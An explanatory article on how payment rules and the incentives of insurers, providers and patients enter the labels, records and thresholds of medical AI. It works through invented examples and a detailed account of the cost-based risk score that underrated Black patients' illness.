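# How the incentives of payers, providers and patients shape medical AI

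## What do payers, providers and patients each want from a medical AI system?

Medical artificial intelligence is software, usually a statistical model fitted to past records, that uses patient data to make predictions, give recommendations or draft documents related to someone's care. Hospitals and clinics use it to read scans, flag patients whose condition may worsen and write up visits, while health insurers use it to help decide which treatments to pay for. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026) reports 2024 survey figures showing that 84% of large insurers in 16 American states used AI for some operational purpose, and 37% of large insurers used it when deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Most of the tools sold for this work are designed for insurers or for providers, meaning the doctors, clinics, hospitals and nursing facilities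 that deliver care, and the patients affected by them are seldom the customers.

Other things equal, payers, providers and patients all want the patient to recover, but they differ over what they will give up for it. A patient weighs the hope of getting better against pain, time and out-of-pocket cost. A provider also has to take in more than it spends, as does a private insurer. The other payers are employers and government programmes that pay on the patient's behalf. How much these aims conflict depends largely on the payment rules.

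Payment rules vary by country, and most of the evidence on them and on medical AI comes from the United States. American findings probably apply only where the payment rules are similar. In *Intervention design for artificial intelligence-enabled macular service implementation*, an interview study of eye care in the English National Health Service, a participant who commissions services said providers could gain by using AI to lower their cost per billable service. The participant did not expect providers to receive a higher tariff for using it.

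### How payment works and what it rewards

Under fee-for-service, the payer pays for each visit, test or procedure. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, or MedPAC, advises Congress on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. MedPAC's *Improving payment incentives in Medicare* (2026) explains why this arrangement encourages more care. Medicare generally bases its fees on average cost, which includes a share of the cost of equipment such as a scanner. Once a clinic owns the scanner, each additional scan tends to be profitable, because the fee exceeds the extra cost of doing it. The effect is stronger for software, because a program that detects diabetic eye disease may cost a great deal to develop and almost nothing to run once more. Fee-for-service also benefits patients, because it gives providers little reason to skimp on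 care or avoid the very sick.

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed sum for each stay, based on the patient's diagnosis-related group, a category of similar cases. A hospital that discharges a patient a day sooner keeps the savings. It still earns more when it admits more patients, or when their records show complicating illnesses, such as diabetes or heart disease, that raise the payment.

Capitation is a fixed payment per patient for a period, whatever care the patient receives, so every service is a cost to whoever receives the payment. The largest American example is Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people who would otherwise use traditional Medicare. According to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), 55% of eligible people had joined such a plan in 2025, and Medicare will pay the plans an average of $16,242 per member in 2026. MedPAC estimates that plans spend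 15% to 18% less on medical services than traditional Medicare would have spent on the same people. This estimate does not show whether the missing care was useful. Plans have reason to cut services that do little good, but the tools they use can also cut care that people need. Capitated insurers also have an incentive to keep their members healthy, but it is weak because members enrol for a year at a time. One study that MedPAC cites suggests that about half leave their plan voluntarily within five years, often before prevention has saved as much as it cost.

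A flat payment per head would make sick people unprofitable, so Medicare uses risk adjustment, which pays plans more for members whose recorded diagnoses make them appear sicker. Plans respond by recording more diagnoses. MedPAC calls this coding intensity, and projects that in 2026 it will raise Medicare Advantage risk scores about 10% above those of similar people in traditional Medicare. A standard correction leaves a gap of about 4%, worth $22 billion. A further $57 billion comes from favourable selection, where plans attract people who cost less than their scores predict. Overall, MedPAC expects Medicare to pay $76 billion, or 14%, more than if the same people had stayed in the traditional programme.

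The industry disputes the size of the coding effect. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare. That analysis puts the coding difference at only 1.5% to 2%. The gap between the estimates matters for the federal budget, but it matters less here because the payment formula itself rewards recording another diagnosis.

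Prior authorization is the approval a provider must get from the payer before giving a service for the payer to cover it. It is used mostly where payers must pay for each service out of a fixed income. HealthLeaders' *MA insurers made nearly 53M prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026) reports, using figures from the health-policy organization KFF, that Medicare Advantage insurers received nearly 53 million requests in 2024, while traditional Medicare received just over 625,000. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that the largest of these insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025. Patients and doctors rarely appealed, but insurers reversed 67% of the denials they did appeal. KFF cautions that a reversal may mean the first decision was wrong, or only that the first request lacked paperwork.

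According to *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026), reworking a denied claim costs a medical practice $25 on average. A denial that stands can save the payer the price of an expensive service. Payers therefore have reason to buy software that reviews requests, and providers have reason to buy software that codes claims, documents care and appeals denials.

These payment systems can also overlap in one patient's care. A Medicare Advantage insurer receives a fixed monthly sum but often pays its doctors for each service, so doctors earn more by providing more services while the insurer keeps more by paying for fewer.

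### Two more weeks in a nursing facility

A hypothetical patient has broken her hip and spent 20 days in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The staff recommend 14 more days. Traditional Medicare covers up to 100 days, but from day 21 patients owe a daily share, $209.50 in 2025 according to MedPAC's *Skilled Nursing Facility Services Payment System* (2024). The extra 14 days would cost her $2,933 unless other insurance covers it.

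The facility earns more from extra days, but not from extra therapy within a day. MedPAC (2024) put marginal profit on traditional Medicare patients at 31% in 2023, meaning that about $31 of every $100 Medicare paid was left after the costs that vary with the number of patients. *Skilled Nursing Facilities*, a guide from the physical therapists' association APTA, explains that the daily rate depends on the patient's condition and not on how much therapy she receives. According to PYA's *Medicare Payment Primers*, some parts of the rate are higher early in a stay, which slightly reduces the incentive to extend it.

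How a software vendor makes money depends on its contract. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes usage-based pricing, where the customer pays per user or per use, from performance-based pricing, where the vendor takes a share of a measured result. That result may be money saved or revenue added rather than a clinical outcome.

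| | Traditional Medicare: the government pays the facility by the day | Medicare Advantage: the government pays an insurer by the month |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Gains 14 days of care; owes up to $2,933 | Gains the same care if the insurer approves it; owes what the plan's terms require, up to a yearly cap |
| Facility | Gains 14 daily payments, well above its added costs | Gains whatever its contract provides, if the insurer approves |
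| Payer | The government pays for 14 more days | The insurer pays from a sum already fixed, and loses money unless the stay prevents something costlier |
| Software vendor | Sells to the facility: gains if it takes a share of added revenue, otherwise earns its usual fee | Sells to the insurer: loses if it takes a share of savings, otherwise earns its usual fee |

The table leaves out whether the two weeks would help her. If she could manage at home, traditional Medicare still gives the facility a reason to keep her, and the insurer's refusal may be better for her.

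Payers and patients can want the same thing. Suppose a surgeon proposes to replace a hip when the pain really comes from the spine. If a capitated insurer refuses, it saves the cost of the operation, and the patient avoids an anaesthetic and weeks of recovery for no benefit. The hospital and the surgeon lose income. MedPAC gives the surgeon's Medicare fee for a hip replacement, including follow-up visits, as $1,162. Software that identifies such operations serves both payer and patient. An insurer's financial motive is a reason to check a refusal, but whether the refusal was right depends on what the treatment would have done for the patient.

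Payers, providers and patients would sometimes disagree even if nobody's income were at stake. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a short but healthy 14-year-old boy who might take growth hormone. The boy may think that possibly gaining two centimetres is worth two years of daily injections. His doctor may give more weight to the rare side effects, and the insurer and the drug maker may each have a different view again. They could agree on every probability and still choose differently, because they value the outcomes differently.

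### The principal-agent problem

These cases all involve what economists call a principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more about the task and has interests of their own, and the principal cannot easily check the agent's work. A doctor may be an agent for three principals at once, because the patient relies on the doctor for care, the insurer relies on the doctor to spend its money sensibly, and the hospital relies on the doctor for revenue.

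*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a doctor deciding whether to consult an AI tool. A doctor who earns something by using the tool uses it on more patients than an altruistic doctor, who cares only about the patient, would. Fear of a lawsuit when the tool errs reduces use. If the payment exactly offsets the expected liability for a group on whom the tool is less accurate, the doctor uses it appropriately for that group but still overuses it for other patients. Making the tool equally accurate for both groups removes the extra liability but not the payment, so the doctor still has a private reason to overuse it. The model gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

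The principal-agent problem applies to medical AI because the people who commission, tune and buy the software are agents with their own incomes to protect, even though the software has none. It also applies because patients can check a model's reasoning even less easily than a doctor's.

### How a predictive model works, and where an interest can enter

To build a model that predicts how long patients will need nursing-facility care, developers gather past cases. Each case has inputs, such as age, diagnoses and whether the patient could walk, and a label, the recorded answer that the model has to predict, here the number of days the patient stayed. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions as close to the labels as it can. The objective is the measure of closeness that training makes as large or as small as possible, such as the average error in days.

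The finished model produces a number for each new patient. Someone chooses the threshold above or below which that number triggers an action, such as a notice ending coverage. Deployment covers the remaining decisions: which organization buys the model, who sees its predictions, and whether staff may overrule them.

The interests of payers, providers and patients can influence a medical AI system at any of these points. For example, its inputs come from records that people wrote partly to get paid, so a model that uses Medicare Advantage diagnoses also picks up the effects of risk adjustment.

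The label, days stayed, is easier to overlook. It is a measurable proxy for days needed, which is what matters. One patient goes home on day 17 because she can climb stairs again, another because her insurer stopped paying, and the database records 17 for both. When a label differs systematically from the outcome it stands in for, the resulting error is called label choice bias. The usual accuracy tests will miss it because they compare the predictions with the same labels.

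Convenience alone often leads developers to choose a poor proxy. Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, note that developers can train a model on cholesterol levels far more easily than on the strokes, amputations and lost eyesight that diabetic patients fear, because those take years to record. Clinical trials have the same weakness. In one review the paper cites, only 18% of diabetes trials used an outcome important to patients as their main measure.

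The objective sets how heavily each kind of error counts. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) uses the example of pneumonia on chest X-rays. If missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should act whenever the chance of pneumonia exceeds 1 in 100, the point at which the two expected harms are equal. The paper reports that penalizing misses 99 times as heavily during training, the obvious way to build in that judgement, can go wrong. If the model cannot learn perfectly, the weighting can change what it extracts from the images as well as how readily it raises an alarm.

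The ratio is a value judgement, and a party's finances may influence it. A payer that pays for treatment but bears little of the harm from a missed case might favour 9 to 1. That would raise the threshold from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 without changing the model's predictions.

How providers are paid affects which AI they will accept. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that providers who earn a fee per review will welcome AI that assists them but oppose it once it can replace those reviews, even where patients would be better off. Salaried providers should object less.

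### Failing the owner and failing the patient

Here, a system's owner is the organization that buys it and decides how to use it. A system can work against its owner's interests. For example, if an insurer relies on a nursing-stay model and stops covering frail patients' stays too early, it may have to pay for new hospital admissions. The patients and the insurer both lose in that case, so the insurer has a strong reason to fix the model.

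Other systems harm patients while doing what their owners bought them to do. Suppose the model accurately predicts the earliest day on which the insurer can stop paying without facing a readmission or a successful appeal. A woman who needed another week of care before she could manage her own stairs loses that week, and no error shows up in the insurer's accounts. Better data and higher accuracy would help with the model that causes readmissions, but here they would only make the cut-off more exact. The two cases may look the same to an outsider, since in both a patient's coverage ended too soon, so it is useful to find out whether the owner would save money by correcting the mistake.

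Both kinds of failure can happen without anyone intending harm. A team may choose length of stay as its label simply because the database contains it. Yu and colleagues describe a much older case, the equation that doctors use to estimate kidney function from a blood test. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black, which researchers had introduced to make the estimate more accurate. In 2020, major hospitals started to challenge the adjustment, partly because of concern that it delayed patients' eligibility for a transplant, and a national task force later recommended an equation without race.

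Medicare's coding problem is similar in this respect. MedPAC attributes the extra diagnoses partly to more thorough record-keeping and partly to fraud, both of which raise payments, and says that the available data are often not enough to tell them apart.

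## How can a payment incentive enter an objective, a label or a threshold?

In his 1975 essay *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr described organizations that want one kind of behaviour but reward another. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward research. Predictive models are especially prone to this problem because training rewards only closeness to the label. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale, and that this bias is harder to detect than other kinds. In medicine, money is often the reason a label differs from what the model is meant to predict.

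### When the label is money

Suppose an insurer wants nurses to phone its sickest members and trains a model to predict each member's cost of care next year. Cost is a natural choice because the insurer already has the figure for every member and its income depends on it.

Training commonly minimizes the average squared error, and for patients with identical inputs, the prediction that does so is their average cost. A well-trained score is therefore the expected cost given the inputs, and it tracks illness only to the extent that illness and cost are correlated.

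In an invented example, each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to the cost of a patient's care. Patients in group B receive $1,000 less care than equally ill patients in group A, perhaps because they live far from a clinic or because their insurer refuses more requests.

- Cost in group A = $2,000 × conditions
- Cost in group B = $2,000 × conditions − $1,000

A model that learns both lines exactly predicts cost without error. But at a score of $8,000, a group A patient has 4 conditions and a group B patient has 4.5, and this gap of half a condition (1,000 ÷ 2,000) is the same at every score. If the nurses phone everyone who scores $8,000 or more, they will call a group A patient with 4 conditions but not a group B patient with 4 conditions, who scores $7,000.

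Better data can make this worse. Suppose the two groups are the same size and equally ill, and the model's only input is the number of conditions. Its best prediction is $2,000 × conditions − $500, which is $500 too low for group A and $500 too high for group B, but equally ill patients get equal scores. If the developers then add an input that reveals the group, such as a postcode or last year's spending, the errors on cost disappear and the model does better on the developers' own test, but the half-condition gap opens up.

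Payment rules can affect a model's label when the model uses spending to measure health. MedPAC estimates that Medicare Advantage plans spend less on their members' care than traditional Medicare would. A model trained on spending from both programmes, with inputs that identified each patient's programme, would probably rate plan members as healthier than equally ill people outside the plans, whether or not the care they didn't receive would have been useful. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) found a similar gap between Black and White patients in a widely used commercial score, even though cost looked like an effective proxy by some measures of accuracy.

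A label that records a decision rather than a sum of money can also carry a payment incentive. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) give the example of an algorithm that automates a radiologist. It predicts the diagnoses radiologists made in the moment, while its designers hope for their considered judgement. If those radiologists freely recommended follow-up scans because their clinic profited from them, a model trained on their recommendations would do the same.

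Economists use the term moral hazard for doctors doing more than they should because it brings them extra income or protects them from risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) argue in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that algorithms can reproduce and even magnify mistakes in human judgement because health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly.

### When payment changes the record

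A diagnosis code reaches a database only after a patient seeks care, a clinician looks for the condition and someone enters the code. Payment can affect each step. Let p be the share of patients who have a condition, s the probability that a patient with the condition gets the code, and f the probability that a patient without it gets the code anyway. Then:

recorded prevalence = s × p + f × (1 − p)

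The first term counts the correct codes and the second counts the false ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clinic has 1,000 patients and 100 of them have a certain condition, so p is 10%. The clinic has no financial reason to code carefully, and it codes 60% of the real cases and wrongly codes 1% of the other patients. That gives 60 + 9 = 69 codes, or 6.9%. A new contract then pays more for patients with the code. The clinic now codes 90% of the real cases and 5% of the other patients, which gives 90 + 45 = 135 codes, or 13.5%, even though the patients' health hasn't changed.

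Of the 66 additional codes, 30 belong to patients whose condition the clinic used to miss, and 36 belong to patients who don't have it. The record now includes more of the patients with the condition, but the code is less reliable. The share of coded patients who have the condition fell from 87% before the contract to 67% after it.

Someone who sees only the 135 codes can't separate these effects, because many combinations of p, s and f give 13.5%. An analyst who assumed that coding habits had stayed the same would solve the equation for p and conclude that 21% of the patients were ill. MedPAC has the same problem with Medicare Advantage diagnoses.

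A model trained to predict the new codes would put the average risk at 13.5% and match the records well. A model that instead uses the codes as inputs, and was trained before the contract, would overestimate the risk of patients who have a code, because the code used to be stronger evidence of illness. If only one insurer pays for the code, two patients in identical health can also get different scores because they have different insurers.

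Records can also understate disease. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that medical data suffer from underdiagnosis where care is substandard or where vulnerable patients have trouble getting it. In the formula, those patients have a low s. Suppose two groups each have a true prevalence of 10% and a false-code rate of 1%, but clinicians record 90% of the real cases in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded prevalence is 9.9% in the first group and 6.9% in the second, so the group with worse access to care appears healthier.

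Diagnosis codes are unreliable even where nobody is trying to raise a bill. In *Machine-Learned Codes from EHR Data Predict Hard Outcomes*, Yin, Shao and colleagues (2025) used 894,154 records of outpatient visits from the US Veterans Administration, which runs its own hospitals. They trained models to estimate how likely each record was to receive each of 200 groups of diagnosis codes. The estimates predicted death or rehospitalization within 90 days better than the codes staff had assigned. Some of that advantage may come from using probabilities, which carry more information than a yes or no.

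Models trained on flawed codes can do better than the codes themselves, probably because haphazard mistakes tend to cancel out over hundreds of thousands of records. Mistakes that follow a payment rule all skew in the same direction, so more records won't remove them.

### Why paying for a measure changes it

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In the clinic example, the code was a fairly good sign of illness until the contract tied payment to it.

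Some proxies stay useful despite Goodhart's law. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes mathematical results on what happens as optimization pushes a proxy higher. The outcome depends on how common extreme values are in the true goal compared with the gap between the proxy and the goal. If they are more common in the goal, raising the proxy keeps helping. As they become more common in the gap, further optimization first stops helping and then does harm.

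These results concern the choice of a model's parameters, but something similar probably happens when a programme selects patients. Ranking people by their number of recorded diagnoses works fairly well as long as differences in illness are larger than differences in how clinics code. But if a few clinics code very aggressively, their patients will make up most of the top of the list, so a programme with only 50 places would do worse with this ranking than one with 5,000.

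One response is to reward the right behaviour more precisely. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show why this can fail. In their model, an agent divides limited attention between tasks, and the principal can measure performance on only some of them. Rewarding a measured task draws attention away from the others. Their example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics say would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

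Their starkest result concerns a builder remodelling a house. The owner can easily check whether the work finished on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. If the owner pays any bonus for finishing on time, the builder puts all their effort into that and the job is worth nothing. On a fixed wage, the builder still does some work, because people don't find all work unpleasant, and is willing to divide their effort as the owner asks. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

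This result assumes that an hour spent on one task makes the other more burdensome. If the tasks support each other, the case for a reward is stronger. A clinic that examines patients more thoroughly to find billable diagnoses may also treat them better, so paying for diagnosis codes is not always harmful.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits the people around a medical AI system better than it fits the software. A salaried doctor, a coder or a vendor's engineer will do some careful work that nobody measures. Training has no equivalent of the fixed wage, so it improves an AI model only on what the objective measures and on whatever correlates with that. The same is true when developers derive the objective from clinicians' ratings of the model's answers, and the raters' own incentives may affect those ratings.

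### When the threshold follows the decision-maker's costs

A model can predict illness well and still serve one party's finances, because someone has to decide how high a risk justifies treatment. Let r be the patient's risk. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, meaning needless treatment, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, meaning missed treatment. Both are costs as the decision-maker bears them. The expected cost of treating is (1 − r) × C_FP, and the expected cost of not treating is r × C_FN. Treating is the cheaper choice when:

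r > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose that needless treatment does a patient 1 unit of harm and missed treatment does 9. The threshold for treating is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1. Now suppose that an insurer gives full weight to those harms but also pays 4 units for every treatment. The insurer's loss from needless treatment is 1 + 4 = 5. Its loss from missed treatment is 9 − 4 = 5, because it saves the price of the treatment. Its threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 5), or 0.5.

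These invented costs lead to opposite decisions for a patient with a 30% risk.

| | Expected cost of treating | Expected cost of not treating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's costs (1 and 9) | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 | Treat |
| Insurer's costs (5 and 5) | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | Don't treat |

The insurer here refuses even though it counts the patient's harm in full. The refusal isn't necessarily wrong, because the 4 units come from premiums or taxes that could pay for someone else's care. In practice, many insurers would bear less than the full harm, which would raise the threshold further.

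Fee-for-service lowers the threshold. If a clinic makes a profit of half a unit on each treatment, it loses 0.5 units when it treats needlessly and 9.5 when it misses a needed treatment, so its threshold is 0.05. With a profit of one unit, the threshold is zero and the clinic gains by treating everybody. In a similar example from Kerr's essay, doctors expect more trouble for missing a disease than for diagnosing one in a healthy person, so they lean towards overdiagnosis, although their patients hope they will avoid both mistakes.

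*Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses an estimate that patients typically benefit from diabetes screening if their risk is above 1.5%. According to the formula, that threshold implies that a missed case is about 66 times as bad as a needless screening. A decision-maker who halved that ratio would screen only people with a risk above about 3%.

Their paper describes a hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient of fairly low weight. A model that ignores race and ethnicity estimates the patient's risk of diabetes at 1.15%, although nearly 2% of such patients have it. If the threshold for screening is 1.5%, the patient misses a useful screening because the estimate is too low. A more accurate model would fix that, but if the threshold were 3%, the patient would still go unscreened.

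### Do doctors' thresholds follow the money?

The usual economic explanation for wasteful care is that doctors rank patients sensibly by risk but set the threshold too low, because they gain from doing more. *Are We Over-Testing?* (Obermeyer and Mullainathan, 2018) examined this explanation for heart attack tests in emergency departments, starting with about 20 million visits by Medicare patients and detailed records from one large hospital. Its model predicted which patients, if tested, would then have a procedure to open a blocked artery.

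Some of the results fit the usual explanation. The least promising 30% of tests cost at least $150,000 per year of life gained, above a commonly used limit of $100,000. But doctors also left untested many patients whom the model rated as high-risk, and those patients had serious complications or died at high rates in the following weeks. A low threshold can't explain why those patients weren't tested. Doctors who tested more also drew their additional patients from the whole range of risk, not just the low end.

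The doctors may have had information that wasn't in the model's data. When the researchers added electrocardiograms to the data, the predicted benefit of testing the riskiest untested patients fell by 25%. They therefore compared doctors at the hospital when chance largely determined which doctor a patient saw. They estimated that using the model's predictions to choose whom to test would find 55% more patients with heart attacks, with no more tests than the low-testing doctors ordered.

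Obermeyer and Mullainathan conclude that doctors' wrong predictions are a major cause of low-value testing, alongside incentives. If they're right, paying less per test would reduce the number of tests without directing them to the right people. It could also damage the data for future models, because hospitals have test results only for the patients they test, and any payment rule that discourages testing leaves them with fewer labels.

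### Putting the costs into training

Developers can build a cost ratio into the training objective or apply it after training by setting the threshold. *Misaligned by Design* compared the two approaches using 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or none. The researchers trained a neural network five times with each method. In the first, they gave each pneumonia image 99 times the weight of any other image. In the second, they trained without weights and then adjusted the predictions to reflect the same 99 to 1 ratio.

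The researchers scored both methods on the weighted penalty, which weighted training is supposed to minimize. Weighted training averaged 0.805 and adjusting afterwards averaged 0.749, about 7% lower. Adjusting afterwards also led to better final classifications, averaging 0.309 against 0.292 on the researchers' scale. It mostly did better for three other chest conditions too, but for two of them the final classifications were equally good.

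The paper traces the weaker learning to the scores that weighting rewards. With only two possible answers, pneumonia or not, the best report under 99 to 1 weights for a patient whose true probability is q is:

99q ÷ (99q + 1 − q)

With the weights, the best score is 92% for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for a patient with a 50% chance. Because both scores are close to the maximum, learning to tell the two patients apart improves the training objective only slightly. Without weights, the best scores are 10% and 50%, and telling the patients apart matters much more.

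The finding has limits. Unadjusted predictions from unweighted training did worse than predictions from weighted training, so the costs still have to enter somewhere. In related work, three of the paper's four authors found a much smaller effect when the model only had to decide whether pneumonia was present.

Adjusting afterwards also keeps the estimate of risk separate from the cost assigned to each mistake, which helps when the parties disagree about costs. A hospital and an insurer could use the same trained model with different cost ratios, and an outsider could see which ratio each had chosen. If the ratio is already in the objective, an outsider who knows the weights can reverse the formula and turn 92% back into 10%, but can't recover distinctions that the model never learned.

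### What an ordinary accuracy test can detect

An ordinary accuracy test uses the recorded labels of patients the developers left out of training. It may check whether patients with higher scores have the label more often, and whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk have the label.

| Where the incentive enters | Example | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
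| Label | Cost stands in for illness | The model passes, and can score better as its bias grows |
| Records, before training | The clinic already codes for payment | The model passes, because the test records contain the same errors |
| Records, after training | Recorded prevalence rises from 6.9% to 13.5% | Predictions stop matching the records, but the test can't show whether illness or coding changed |
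| Objective | Pneumonia images count 99 times as much | Calibration reveals the inflated scores; the weaker learning shows only in comparison with another model |
| Threshold | 0.1 becomes 0.5 | The scores are exactly as accurate as before |

Changing the threshold affects the share of decisions that turn out to be correct, the most familiar measure of accuracy, but that share can rise even as total harm to patients rises. Suppose 100 patients each have a 30% risk. With a threshold of 0.1, they all get treatment, and the decision is correct for the 30 who needed it. With a threshold of 0.5, none of them get treatment, and the decision is correct for the 70 who didn't need it. Accuracy rises from 30% to 70%. If needless treatment does a patient 1 unit of harm and missed treatment does 9, the total harm rises from 70 units to 270.

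## What happened when an algorithm predicted cost in place of need?

The best-documented case of label choice bias in medicine involves a commercial risk score that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help. Outside researchers can rarely examine such products, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), had access to the score's inputs, label and predictions, and to data on the patients' later health. They found that the score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

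The study didn't name the product. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest health insurer in the United States. By industry estimates, hospitals, insurers and government agencies apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

### How the programme chose patients

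A high-risk care management programme gives people with complicated illnesses more support than an ordinary clinic can, such as a dedicated nurse, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Hospitals hope to deal with problems before they lead to an emergency. Because the programmes are expensive, hospitals have to ration places. Ideally they would pick the patients who would benefit most, but that is hard to estimate. They therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and buy a score that ranks patients by future need.

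The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received information from their records and considered whether the programme would help them.

The sample consisted of primary care patients whom the hospital treated under risk-based contracts between 2013 and 2015. Under such contracts, the hospital bears some of the extra cost if its patients' care is more expensive than expected. Of these patients, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 identified as White with no other race or ethnicity. Many appeared in more than one year, so the comparisons use about 100,000 patient-years of data. All patients had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare.

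The algorithm was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in a given year from the previous year's insurance claims, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. Its developers excluded race from these inputs.

### Equal scores, unequal health

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than White patients' 3.8. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier research on these measures, the researchers calculated that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in the death rate and the blood sugar gap a 30% difference.

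The score looked fair when judged by costs, which were similar for Black and White patients with similar scores. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Both results can be true because less money was spent on Black patients' care for the same amount of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the gap was $1,144, so the mix of diseases explains only about a third of the $1,801 gap. Black patients also received different care, with less inpatient surgery and fewer specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis.

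Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain this. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and childcare, and that discrimination and mistrust also reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a trial in Oakland that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors. Those with a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care their doctor recommended.

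A comparison of average scores would not have revealed this. Black patients were sicker than White patients on average, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, and their care cost more, at $8,442 a year against $7,540. Their average score was therefore slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th. It would have been higher still if spending on their care had matched how sick they were.

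This kind of score can reflect how much care patients use through its inputs as well as its label. Optum's *Symmetry Risk Engine* (2022), a white paper on a later version of the technology behind Impact Pro, works through the cost score of a 62-year-old woman with diabetes and high blood pressure. Her score is 5.16, meaning that her expected costs are about five times the average. Her diabetes diagnosis and its severity add only 0.18, while her 15 recent clusters of diabetes-related contact with clinicians add 1.31, more than anything else in her profile. With only 5 of these clusters and no other changes, her score would have been about 4.29. Frequent visits often mean that someone is getting worse, so it makes sense for the model to count them. But an equally ill woman who can't get appointments will get a lower score.

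The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how the gap affected places in the programme. Whenever a White patient above the cut-off had fewer chronic conditions than a Black patient below it, they swapped the two, and they continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

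The 46.5% figure, the study's most quoted result, is better read as a measure of how large the gap was than as an estimate of what a better algorithm would achieve. The simulation used the conditions that patients actually had that year, which cannot be known in advance, and it only replaced White patients with Black ones. The researchers also trained new models, which give a more realistic idea of the effect of a different label.

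### Three labels from the same data

They built three models from the same hospital data, again leaving out race, and changed only the label. The first predicted total cost. The second predicted avoidable cost, which they defined as the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many of the patient's chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained each model on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest.

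The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. The middle three columns give these patients' share of all costs or conditions in the test population.

| Label | Total cost | Avoidable cost | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
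| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

As expected, each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others'. A developer who looked only at the middle columns could have justified choosing any of the three. The racial make-up of the group varied far more, with the Black share nearly doubling from the total cost model to the chronic conditions model.

The experiment is strong evidence that the label caused much of the disparity, because the patients, inputs and training method were the same each time. It also suggests that a hospital that switched from predicting total cost to predicting chronic conditions would have enrolled people responsible for a smaller share of its spending (12.1% instead of 16.5%), but for almost the same share of the emergency and hospital costs that the programme was supposed to prevent.

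### Why doctors' review corrected little

In its defence, Optum said the cost model was one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient, according to a statement quoted by Morse in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. The hospital did involve doctors in the choice, so the researchers could check how much difference they made.

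The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. In a simulation that enrolled the same proportion of patients at each score level but picked them at random, 18.3% were Black, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The patients actually enrolled accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, and the randomly chosen ones for 3.4%. So among patients with similar scores, the real process, including doctors' decisions, was no better than random selection at finding those with the most chronic conditions.

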